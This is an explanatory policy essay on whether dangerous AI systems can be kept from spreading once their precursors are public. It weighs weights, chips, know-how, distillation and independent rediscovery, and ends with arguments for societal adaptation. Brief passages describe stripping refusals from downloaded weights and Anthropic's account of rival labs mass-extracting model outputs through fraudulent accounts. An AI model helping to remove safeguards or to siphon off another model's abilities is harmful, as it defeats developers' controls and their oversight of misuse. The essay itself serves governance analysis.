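# Whether dangerous AI software can still be sequestered once its precursors are public

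## What it means to sequester AI software, and what its precursors are

To sequester software is to keep it, or something others would need to build it, within a limited group so that outsiders can neither use nor recreate it. In artificial intelligence, the question of whether to do this tends to come up late, after researchers have published a method and companies and universities have adopted it. Someone then notices that the method, developed further, might produce a system that helps people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, or one that its own developers cannot control. By then, copies of the method are on thousands of hard drives. Whether anyone can still withhold something important is a practical question for the companies that build AI models and the governments that oversee them, and people who work on AI risk disagree about the answer.

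### The case

The situation has a simple structure:

> A breakthrough B is public, and someone could build a dangerous system D by adding further steps to B. Nobody has built D yet, or only a few groups have. A government, a company or a coalition wants to keep everyone else from building D or getting hold of it.

The transformer is a very clear example of a precursor. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers), and it underlies the large language models behind today's chatbots. The researchers were working on machine translation. Their main result was a score of 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, a little over two points above the best earlier systems, and a careful reviewer would probably have seen no reason in that to ask for secrecy. They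 also left out very little. They published the equations, layer sizes and training schedule, used standard collections of translated sentences, and put their code online. They trained the models on one machine with eight graphics chips. Deleting the paper now would achieve nothing, because any reader who kept a copy could post it again.

So anyone who wants to stop D has to focus on whatever D requires that B does not supply. People often confuse three different aims here.

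One way to sequester AI software is to withhold a finished system. The developer keeps it in-house or lets customers use it only through the developer's own servers, so that no copy gets out. This does not prevent independent redevelopment, in which another group builds an equivalent system without seeing the original.

Another way to sequester D is to withhold the missing steps. D may not exist, but some group knows how to get from B to D, or is close to knowing, and stays silent. In this case the group has to guard knowledge, which employees can take with them when they change jobs.

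Someone might instead want to halt further work on B. If nobody has found the missing steps, there is nothing to hide, and the aim is to stop people from looking for them. Strictly speaking, this isn't sequestration, and it demands much more because it requires authority over researchers who hold no secret.

The distinction matters because people regularly use objections to one aim against another. For example, the fact that the transformer is public doesn't show that a company can't guard a model it trained last month, and the spread of stolen files is no argument against banning research whose results don't yet exist. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a catalogue of measures for governments, list the protection of models and algorithmic secrets separately from the prohibition of particular lines of research. Scher (2026),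 in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, explains that a government might want both because securing today's algorithms and data would delay a forbidden project at the start, but would give no continuing assurance that the project had not advanced on its own.

### What a modern model is made from

A precursor here is anything that goes into a dangerous AI system. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs (data, algorithms and computing power) and add the human talent that combines them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for national security policy, divides what states should secure into inputs, such as chips and research ideas, and outputs, such as trained models. This division is useful, but the categories overlap because one project's output can be another's input, so a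 list of precursors has to include finished models too.

*Ideas* are the easiest precursors to pass on. The important ones here are algorithmic insights, such as the transformer, into how to build or train models that are more capable for the same computing power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that companies keep many newer insights secret for commercial reasons, and that theft of these secrets probably gets less attention than theft of models.

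*Code* turns an idea into a running program. It takes labour to write. A published program saves a newcomer that labour, but a published description doesn't always.

*Training data* are the examples a model learns from. The English-to-German transformer learned from about 4.5 million pairs of sentences. Developers now also build practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its score. Scher counts high-quality environments among the things a company could keep to itself.

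*Weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The larger of the two main transformer models in the 2017 paper had 213 million of them. A thief would want the weights because whoever has the file can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals.

*Computing power* comes from specialised chips. The usual measure of how much of it went into a model is training compute, the total number of calculations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Vaswani and colleagues estimated theirs by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each and the running time. For the larger model that means eight chips at 9.5 trillion operations per second for three and a half days:

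8 × (9.5 × 10¹²) × 302,400 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

By 2024, policy discussions had settled on figures like 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute as a threshold for regulating the largest models, which is more than four million times as much. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips.

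*Know-how* is what a developer would still need after obtaining all of the above, such as knowing which settings to try or how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from each other and never fully write down. The contribution notes in the 2017 paper show some of the work behind it, crediting one researcher with tuning and evaluating "countless model variants". Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills that matter at the frontier.

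Weights can substitute for most of the other precursors on this list. A person who downloads them gets the benefit of the data, the chips and much of the know-how without having any of these. It therefore matters a great deal whether a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release decisions, contrasts open release with hosted access. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can monitor users, cut some of them off, or withdraw the model. After an open release it can do none of this, and a sophisticated user can remove the built-in safeguards. Weights released only to selected people may also spread further. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the files on several websites, according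 to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023).

A model's abilities can spread even if its weights stay secret. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on some of the stronger model's abilities. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but competitors can distill them too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) extracted more than 16 million exchanges from the company's Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, concentrating on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic has an interest in this claim, since it sells Claude and argues for export controls in the same document. But the technique itself is not in doubt, and it can be cheap. In March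 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. They later took their model, Alpaca, offline over cost and safety concerns, but Anderljung and colleagues note that the code and instructions for repeating the work remained available.

### Why the comparison with chemicals and uranium only goes so far

The word "precursor" comes from chemistry and has a legal meaning in arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) publishes, defines a precursor as any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical. Schedules attached to the treaty list the substances that inspectors verify. Two physical facts make this scheme workable. The reaction uses up the precursor, converting it into another chemical, which Singapore Customs' *Glossary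 and Useful Links* calls "consumption". Precursors also have bulk, so making a second batch of a weapon requires a second delivery.

Nuclear inspectors likewise measure material in kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount at which one can no longer rule out the possibility of a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the current values as 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 for highly enriched uranium. If a plant's records show more material than its stores hold, some is missing.

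Software can't be tracked this way, because a copy costs almost nothing and making one leaves the original in place. Software is also what economists call non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use doesn't reduce another's. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI-driven persuasion, notes that a thief can spread stolen model weights across the internet but can't copy a stolen centrifuge. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, adds that software crosses borders easily and that anyone can modify it instantly.

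Arms control still has some lessons for AI. Nuclear weapons also have a copyable part, the design information, and Sastry and colleagues point out that access to it has often not been enough to produce a bomb. The scarcity of material limited the spread of weapons even as the ideas spread. If AI were the same, public ideas would be tolerable as long as chips stayed scarce, which is roughly why some people want to base control on chips. But the parallel fails once a model's weights are released. Most of the cost of a model lies in training, and someone with moderate expertise can skip that step by downloading the weights, whereas copying a bomb design does not supply the enriched uranium.

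The comparison between chips and uranium is imperfect. Training doesn't use chips up, so they are more like centrifuges, and the same cluster can train a permitted model one month and a forbidden one the next. Chips also aren't radioactive, which makes them harder to detect at a border.

### A test for what can still be sequestered

A precursor is sequesterable if it meets four conditions:

1. It is not yet public.
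2. It has no ready substitute.
3. It is costly to recreate.
4. Someone can find out who holds it and cut them off.

A precursor must meet all four conditions. Secrecy is worthless if an equally good alternative is on open sale. Having no alternative helps only briefly if a competent team could make one in a month, and even a rare and expensive precursor will spread if nobody can tell who has it. The first condition can fail overnight if an insight is published, and unlike the others, it cannot then be restored.

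What counts as a substitute depends on the danger in question. Commey gives the example of a model that is good enough to replace another for finding software flaws, but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. There are also several ways to get a substitute, among them independent development, theft, distillation and a rival's release, and an outsider needs only the fastest. In Commey's model each route *j* has a constant rate λ*ⱼ*, the chance per unit of time that it succeeds. If the routes are independent, their rates add up, and the expected wait is

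E[*T*] = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )

Suppose that independent development would take four years on average, theft also four, and waiting for a rival's release two. The rates are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 per year, which sum to 1, so the expected wait until the first route succeeds is one year. If security improves until theft is impossible, the rates sum to 0.75 and the expected wait rises to sixteen months, only four months longer. The figures are invented and real routes are surely not independent (a leak, for example, speeds up everyone's development), but the arithmetic shows why closing one route can add little delay.

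D requires every precursor, so denying an outsider just one is enough to keep D from them, provided that every route to that precursor is closed. It therefore makes sense to look for the strongest row in the table below instead of averaging the rows.

| Precursor | Not yet public? | No ready substitute? | Costly to recreate? | Holders detectable and excludable? | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
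| Published ideas (the transformer) | No | No | No | No | Not sequesterable |
| Unpublished algorithmic insights | Yes, until a leak | Uncertain | Varies | Hardly | Doubtful, perhaps briefly |
| Code | Partly | Often fails, given public code | Moderately | Hardly | Weak |
| Training data | Private collections only | Uncertain | Often, for private data | Partly | Possible for private data |
| Weights of open-weight models | No | No | Yes, but nobody needs to | No | Not sequesterable |
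| Weights of closed models | Yes | Depends on rivals and distillation | Yes | Partly | Possible for a time |
| AI chips | Not freely available | Yes, for large training runs | Yes, very | Yes | Strongest candidate |
| Know-how | Partly | Yes, for now | Yes | Partly | Partial |

The nearest published precedent for the "detectable and excludable" column is a set of ratings by Sastry and colleagues. They rate computing power high on both properties, algorithms low on both, and talent in the middle on both. They rate data and trained models as moderately excludable but hard to detect. The remaining columns are rougher judgements, and a verdict could change with the particular D. For example, the chips row would be much less reassuring for a dangerous system that needs little computing power.

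Three rows seem especially open to dispute. Closed weights pass the test only as long as they stay closed, and Scher thinks corporate security is unlikely to hold against a well-resourced state. Private data are worth guarding only if outsiders can't make data that are as good, which is an empirical question. Know-how may be less safe than it looks. A skilled researcher takes years to train and can't be copied, but a free society has limited means of controlling where researchers work or what they tell each other. AI companies are also trying to automate the research itself. If they succeed, the skill that a few thousand people now have will be contained in a file of weights, as easy to copy as any other, and a group with that file would need only the chips to run it.

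## Why others can rebuild what one group withholds

A company can guard its servers perfectly and still lose its lead to independent redevelopment. People who think it futile to withhold AI software usually have this in mind. With B as the public breakthrough and D as the dangerous system, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Once B is public, many groups start from the same place. They read the same papers, run the same code and get stuck on the same problems.
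2. The next step towards D therefore comes within reach of many groups at about the same time.
3. When one group takes that step, the others find out that it works, even if they find out nothing else. Investors who wouldn't fund a gamble may fund a second attempt at something that has already succeeded.
4. One success elsewhere ends the first group's monopoly, and if the second group publishes, everyone can have D.

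The last claim is close to true by definition, although the second group might also stay silent, in which case two groups hold the secret. The other three are claims about how invention works, and history offers some ways to check them. The argument also doesn't specify how long any of this takes. A historian would call two inventions five years apart nearly simultaneous, but five years is a long time for someone patching software or stockpiling vaccines.

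### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including Newton and Leibniz's calculus. They thought that once the necessary earlier inventions existed, somebody would put them together. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is normal and that discovery by only one person needs explaining. Scientists often drop a project when they read that someone else has finished it, so a discovery may look unique only because its publication stopped everyone else. If a group hides a result, its rivals don't get the news that would have made them stop.

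Merton worked from 264 cases. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiple discoveries by computer, in citation records for about 40 million journal articles. They gave each paper a disruption score:

score = (*Nᵢ* − *Nⱼ*) / (*Nᵢ* + *Nⱼ* + *Nₖ*)

Here *Nᵢ* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *Nⱼ* the number that cite both, and *Nₖ* the number that cite only the references. A high score means that later authors cite the paper in place of the work it built on. If several high-scoring papers have the same most-cited reference, Li and colleagues count them as a multiple discovery. They applied this method to 12,564 influential papers and found that breakthroughs do come in multiples. A few had far more discoverers than they would if the numbers scattered around a common average (a Poisson distribution), as Merton had assumed.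 Merton's own list has the same long tail. So even if multiple discovery is common, that is a poor guide to how many groups are close to one particular D.

It is less clear that the discoveries in this count were independent. Two papers with a common ancestor may also have influenced each other. Li and colleagues cite the double helix as an example, crediting it separately to Watson and Crick and to Franklin and Gosling, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results. The data also exclude conference papers, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their work. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) applies a stricter criterion. Of 80 papers annotated for that study, 34 explicitly acknowledge an independent discovery of the same thing. Another 30 looked like simultaneous discoveries only because the same authors had spread one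 finding over several publications.

Some cases from mathematics are clearer examples of independent discovery, because the people involved could hardly have talked. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) includes Cook's theorem, a founding result on which problems computers can solve quickly. Stephen Cook proved it in North America, and Leonid Levin found it independently in the Soviet Union. The paper also discusses the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in sums of powers, which Takakazu Seki found in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland. Historians of that case find it striking because the discovery is so specific and no general trend in science made it inevitable.

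Machine learning researchers have also made the same discoveries independently. Between 1970 and the mid-1980s, several people separately worked out backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how a network's numbers should change. In December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted a paper on the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data. Three DeepMind researchers posted essentially the same method the following month, and Kingma and Welling later noted that this work was independent. In November 2016, two groups published the same method for training networks that make discrete choices within days of each other, and each gave it a different name.

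These researchers all published freely. OpenAI withheld more when it released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It published test scores and a general description, but not the training method or the model's raw reasoning. In January 2025 two Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek and Moonshot, described on the same day how they had trained models with similar scores. OpenAI then alleged that DeepSeek had distilled its models, so the work may not have been fully independent. The case still fits the claim that news of a success prompts others to attempt the same thing.

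### Secrets that outsiders worked out

Encryption without a shared secret key is a better test, because its first inventors hid even the fact that they had succeeded. Traditionally, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and by the 1960s the British armed forces were struggling to manage all the keys they needed. James Ellis, who worked on the problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, assumed like everyone else that a shared key was unavoidable. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he then came across a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line to drown out the speaker for any eavesdropper, and then subtract it. The two people needed no shared secret because the receiver took part in the encryption.

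By 1970 Ellis had proved that written messages could be sent this way in principle, but he didn't know enough number theory to find a practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers and sends out their product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the two primes, which are extremely hard to recover from the product. Malcolm Williamson found another method soon afterwards.

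GCHQ told nobody outside government cryptography about its work on public-key methods. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publicly proposed public-key cryptography, including a key-agreement method almost identical to Williamson's. In 1977 Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published the RSA algorithm, of which Cocks's method is a special case. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997.

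So GCHQ kept its secret for 27 years and was ahead for about six, counting from Ellis's proof, or three and a half, counting from Cocks's method to RSA. Its rivals had no news of success to encourage them. They also went further in some directions. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, never occurred to the British. (He also writes that they did not see their invention as a solution to the problem of managing keys, which is hard to square with Ellis's account.)

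This may not generalise, because secrets that nobody rediscovers don't appear in the historical record. Other secrets in the same field lasted longer. Researchers at IBM knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, but kept quiet about it at the request of the US National Security Agency. It reached the open literature only around 1990.

Hiding a success can also reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, looked through foreign journals for reactions to his work. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded from the journals alone that they were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a programme. Soviet intelligence had already learned of Western bomb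 research by September 1941, according to the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*.

The silence about fission was informative because physicists had published freely on it until shortly before. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so an outsider would learn less from one more missing paper. But companies advertise what their models can do. When a firm sells access to D or boasts about it to investors, its rivals learn directly that D exists and don't have to infer it from missing papers, as Flerov did with the American bomb project.

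### What does not fit on paper

Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than they should have if knowing they were possible and having the literature were enough to build them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) attribute part of the delay to the tacit knowledge that a bomb programme needs. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes them contrasting this with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. The usual example of tacit knowledge is knowing how to ride a bicycle.

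The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, expected design to be the easy part, so Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining the design laboratory at Los Alamos. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Even with excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, the Soviets took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain, which had had scientists at Los Alamos, also took longer than the Manhattan Project.

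MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented". If the designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to repeat something like the original process of invention. In 1995, the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

An American experiment seems to suggest the opposite. The National Security Archive (2025) has released declassified records of the Nth Country Experiment, run at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California. The name reflected a worry about which country would be the next, or *n*th, to get nuclear weapons after the first four. In 1964 the laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. Robert Selden joined them the next year, and none of the three had worked on weapons before.

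To prevent hints, the laboratory let the three put questions to the supervising committee only in writing, because, as Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) explain in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, a raised eyebrow can be a security leak. By the end of 1966 they had a design, after about three person-years of work, almost half of which went into reports and other documentation. They had chosen a harder type of bomb than necessary, partly because it was a more interesting problem. A weapons designer at Livermore told them that it would have produced an explosion on the order of Hiroshima's.

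In the *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the three men listed two advantages they had over Los Alamos. They could read twenty years of published physics, and they knew that a bomb was possible. Dobson thought the second mattered more, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026).

The Soviet and Livermore cases are compatible because they concern different stages of the work. Livermore asked only for a design on paper, excluding engineering, fabrication and the production of plutonium, whereas the Soviets had to build a bomb. The Soviets' four years include the time it took to make plutonium in a country that the war had devastated, so nobody can tell how much of the delay came from missing skills. The Livermore physicists also had help beyond public sources, because senior staff ran calculations for them. James Frank, who edited the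 reports, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American PhDs. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. The evidence suggests that a few able outsiders can work out the basic design, but that a finished weapon takes an organisation and a lot of material. This helps to explain why only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

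Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a country needs for a nuclear bomb: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can manage a large project, and somewhere to build and test the device. AI doesn't require several of these because it is software. Once someone has written a correct training program, anyone with the chips can run it without manufacturing any parts. A small test run shows within hours or days whether an idea works, so an inexperienced group can learn by trial and error. Scher estimates that AI has thousands or tens of thousands of skilled people at the frontier, compared with those few dozen bomb designers, and nobody expects all the AI experts to retire without successors.

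The largest training runs are different because they tie up thousands of chips for months and leave a team little room for failure, so people who have done one before are very valuable. For these runs, the Soviet experience is probably the better guide. If small experiments are enough to find the missing step to D, AI is much more like the Nth Country Experiment, except that a team wouldn't need a scarce material like plutonium to build what it had designed. Neither comparison supports much confidence that a competent, well-funded rival would fail for good, since even the Soviet case is one of delay.

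### How long the wait might be

A simple model helps show how long such a delay could last. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that 20 independent groups are trying to take the missing step to D, and that each succeeds at a constant rate of 5% a year. As with the different routes to a substitute in the previous section, the rates add up, so the combined rate is λ = 20 × 0.05 = 1 per year. In a very short time Δ*t* the chance that nobody succeeds is 1 − λΔ*t*. Multiplying these chances together over a period *t* gives

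P(no success by time *t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

The median wait is the time at which this probability falls to one half, which is *t* = ln 2 / λ, or about 0.7 years. (The average wait is a full year, because a few very long waits pull it up.)

Suppose that laws, secrecy or persuasion deter 90% of the effort. The combined rate then falls to 0.1 per year, and the median wait grows tenfold to 6.9 years, which seems worthwhile.

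Unfortunately the rate is unlikely to stay constant. As chips and methods improve, more groups can afford to try and each of them can try more often. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, expects smaller, cheaper and open-weight models to widen the pool of possible builders in this way. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that falling costs triple the rate every year, so that λ(*t*) = λ₀ × 3*ᵗ*, where λ₀ is the rate at the start. The λ*t* in the formula above then gives way to the rate added up over time:

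*H*(*t*) = ∫₀*ᵗ* λ₀ 3*ˢ* d*s* = λ₀ (3*ᵗ* − 1) / ln 3

The median wait is the time at which *H*(*t*) reaches ln 2. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(1 + ln 2 × ln 3 / λ₀) / ln 3

| Share of effort deterred | Starting rate per year | Median wait, constant rate | Median wait, rate triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 90% | 0.1 | 6.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.01 | 69 years | 4.0 years |
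| 99.9% | 0.001 | 693 years | 6.0 years |

Each further tenfold cut in effort multiplies the wait by ten if the rate is constant, but adds only about two years if the rate triples every year. The last two rows are harder to achieve than they may look, because 99% of 20 groups is more than 19 of them. If 19 groups give up completely and one carries on at full effort, the starting rate is 0.05 and the median wait is about two and a half years. A much longer wait would require the coalition to reach all 20 groups.

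Assuming that groups succeed or fail independently shortens these waits more than any other assumption. Real groups read the same papers and hire from the same few universities, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the 20 groups follow only four approaches, and all groups using the same approach succeed or fail together, there are in effect four groups, and the constant-rate wait with no deterrence rises from 0.7 years to 3.5. The step might also be impossible with current methods, in which case every group fails. If there is a 40% chance of that, the median wait at a constant rate of 1 is 1.8 years. If the chance is above 50%, there is no median wait, because more likely than not nobody succeeds.

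D may also require two hard steps where everyone had expected one, and then it matters a lot whether groups share partial results. Suppose again that there are 20 groups and no deterrence, and that each group completes each step at a constant rate of 5% a year. If whoever takes the first step publishes it, all 20 can start on the second immediately, and the median wait for D is 1.7 years. If everybody keeps the first step secret, each group has to take both steps on its own, and the median wait is 5.7 years. Secrecy about an intermediate result can delay D even when every group is capable of finding that result, but the delay is much shorter if someone is likely to publish anyway.

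### The least cautious group

In the model, every group that can build D does so. Real groups also have to decide whether they should, and most might decide against it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), gives a reason why their restraint may not help much.

Imagine *N* groups that each want what is best for everyone and are considering the same action, such as publishing the missing step. The action has a true value *V*, which nobody knows. Each group makes its own estimate, which is *V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *V* is negative, a group acts wrongly only when its error is large enough to hide the harm. Call the chance of this *p*. The chance that at least one group acts is then

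P = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*

If *V* is −1 and the groups' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chance *p* that any given group goes ahead is about 16%. With four groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or reckless, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be further from the truth the more groups there are.

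Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, they write, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four had decided to keep it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, believed that nuclear secrecy was bad for democracy, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a more sympathetic example. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British programme. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

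The curse makes deterrence less effective than the waiting-time model suggests. Warnings and voluntary agreements work best on groups that were already worried about D. If they persuade 18 of 20 groups, the remaining two are probably the ones that think the danger is exaggerated, and those two may well take fewer precautions with D once they have it. Commercial rivalry, which Bostrom and colleagues leave out of their model, would make this worse.

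As a remedy, "The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a principle of conformity, under which a group in this position should be less willing to act alone than its own estimate of the value of acting would suggest. In one version of the paper's model, a group should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when two groups face the choice, and 1 when four do. The principle requires groups to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and to care about the common good.

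*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to treating lone action as a problem, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. This is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, since dissenters have often been right. It has less force when the action is releasing model weights or the missing step to D, because publication cannot be undone, whereas a group that was wrong to hold back can still publish a year later.

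## The view that withholding comes too late and society should prepare

If many groups can rebuild D, and the least cautious of them is likely to publish it, a plan that depends on keeping D secret will probably fail eventually. Some people conclude that governments should concentrate on making D less harmful once it is out. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a capability, given how far it has already spread. They proposed it as a complement to controls on AI, which get harder to maintain as the number of developers grows and which block good uses along with bad ones. Others think most of the controls are a mistake.

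### The case against nonproliferation

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many people can get powerful AI, including export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models.

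People who hold this view argue that nobody could enforce a policy of withholding for long. Many organisations publish their complete code, data and training methods. Any government or rich company can afford to train a leading model, so the policy would need unprecedented cooperation between states. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the price, so more groups can afford it. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, and monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. To keep enforcing the policy, a government would need increasingly "draconian" measures.

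People who hold this view also think that trying to withhold the software would do harm. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes all the products built on it, much as worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A country that had relied on secrecy would be unprepared when someone leaked the weights. If only a few companies know how to build the best models, only their staff have the deep access that some safety research needs.

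Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pursue resilience instead, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Their example is phishing, which uses emails to trick people into giving up passwords. A model can't distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing email from a request for a fraudulent one, because the difference lies in what the user does with the email. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

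In 2026 the same two writers estimated, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. They offer two precedents. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to find flaws, have for years worked on a scale that no human could match. Anyone could download them, and they became mainly defensive tools. The US government also once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

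Encryption is a weak precedent for D because it mostly protects its users. Fuzzers are a better precedent, but they helped because software makers could fix the flaws that fuzzers found. The estimate of a few months is also a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. If a secret lasts only that long, hospitals and power companies have only those months to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that American governments have done little to make them resilient. They don't reject every control, since they call chip export controls a modest intervention and think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

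### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a narrower argument that covers only people who would use AI to do harm. She shares most of the concerns of nonproliferation's supporters, agreeing that AI could make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, that society can't yet reliably stop them, and that a single attack could kill thousands or millions. But she doesn't think the answer is to indefinitely prevent the spread of models with these capabilities.

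Toner's reason is that policy can have two kinds of target. A frontier target is whatever the best models can do now. Building the best model costs more every year, so few groups can do it and a government can keep track of them. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. The first model with that ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly, and Toner writes that a gaming chip in a laptop is often enough a couple of years later. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem because smallpox remains just as deadly when a better model comes out.

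She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few large stockpiles. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the rate of decline. Suppose that a capability costs *C*₀ to reproduce when it first appears, and that the cost falls by a factor *r* every year. It reaches some lower level *C*₁, which a criminal group could afford, after

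*t* = ln(*C*₀ / *C*₁) / ln *r*

years. A fall from $100 million to $1 million takes 4.2 years if the cost drops threefold a year, and two years if it drops tenfold. (The figures are invented.) An open-weight release can end the wait at any moment.

Toner calls this wait an adaptation buffer, and wants society to use it as follows:

1. Developers' tests show that a dangerous capability has arrived or is about to. People then know what attackers will soon be able to do.
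2. For a while, only the developers and the people they choose have access to it.
3. Defenders use this time to prepare. Against hacking, they might train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into widely used security software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Against pathogens, they might screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, watch for outbreaks, and develop drugs that work against many viruses.
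4. Cheaper or open-weight models catch up, and attackers get the capability too. The damage they can do depends on how much the defenders have done.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access to a capability, and better forecasting can lengthen it by letting defenders start sooner. Toner supports both. She opposes withholding a capability for good, but she is glad that companies keep their newest models private and that open equivalents come months or years later. She reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

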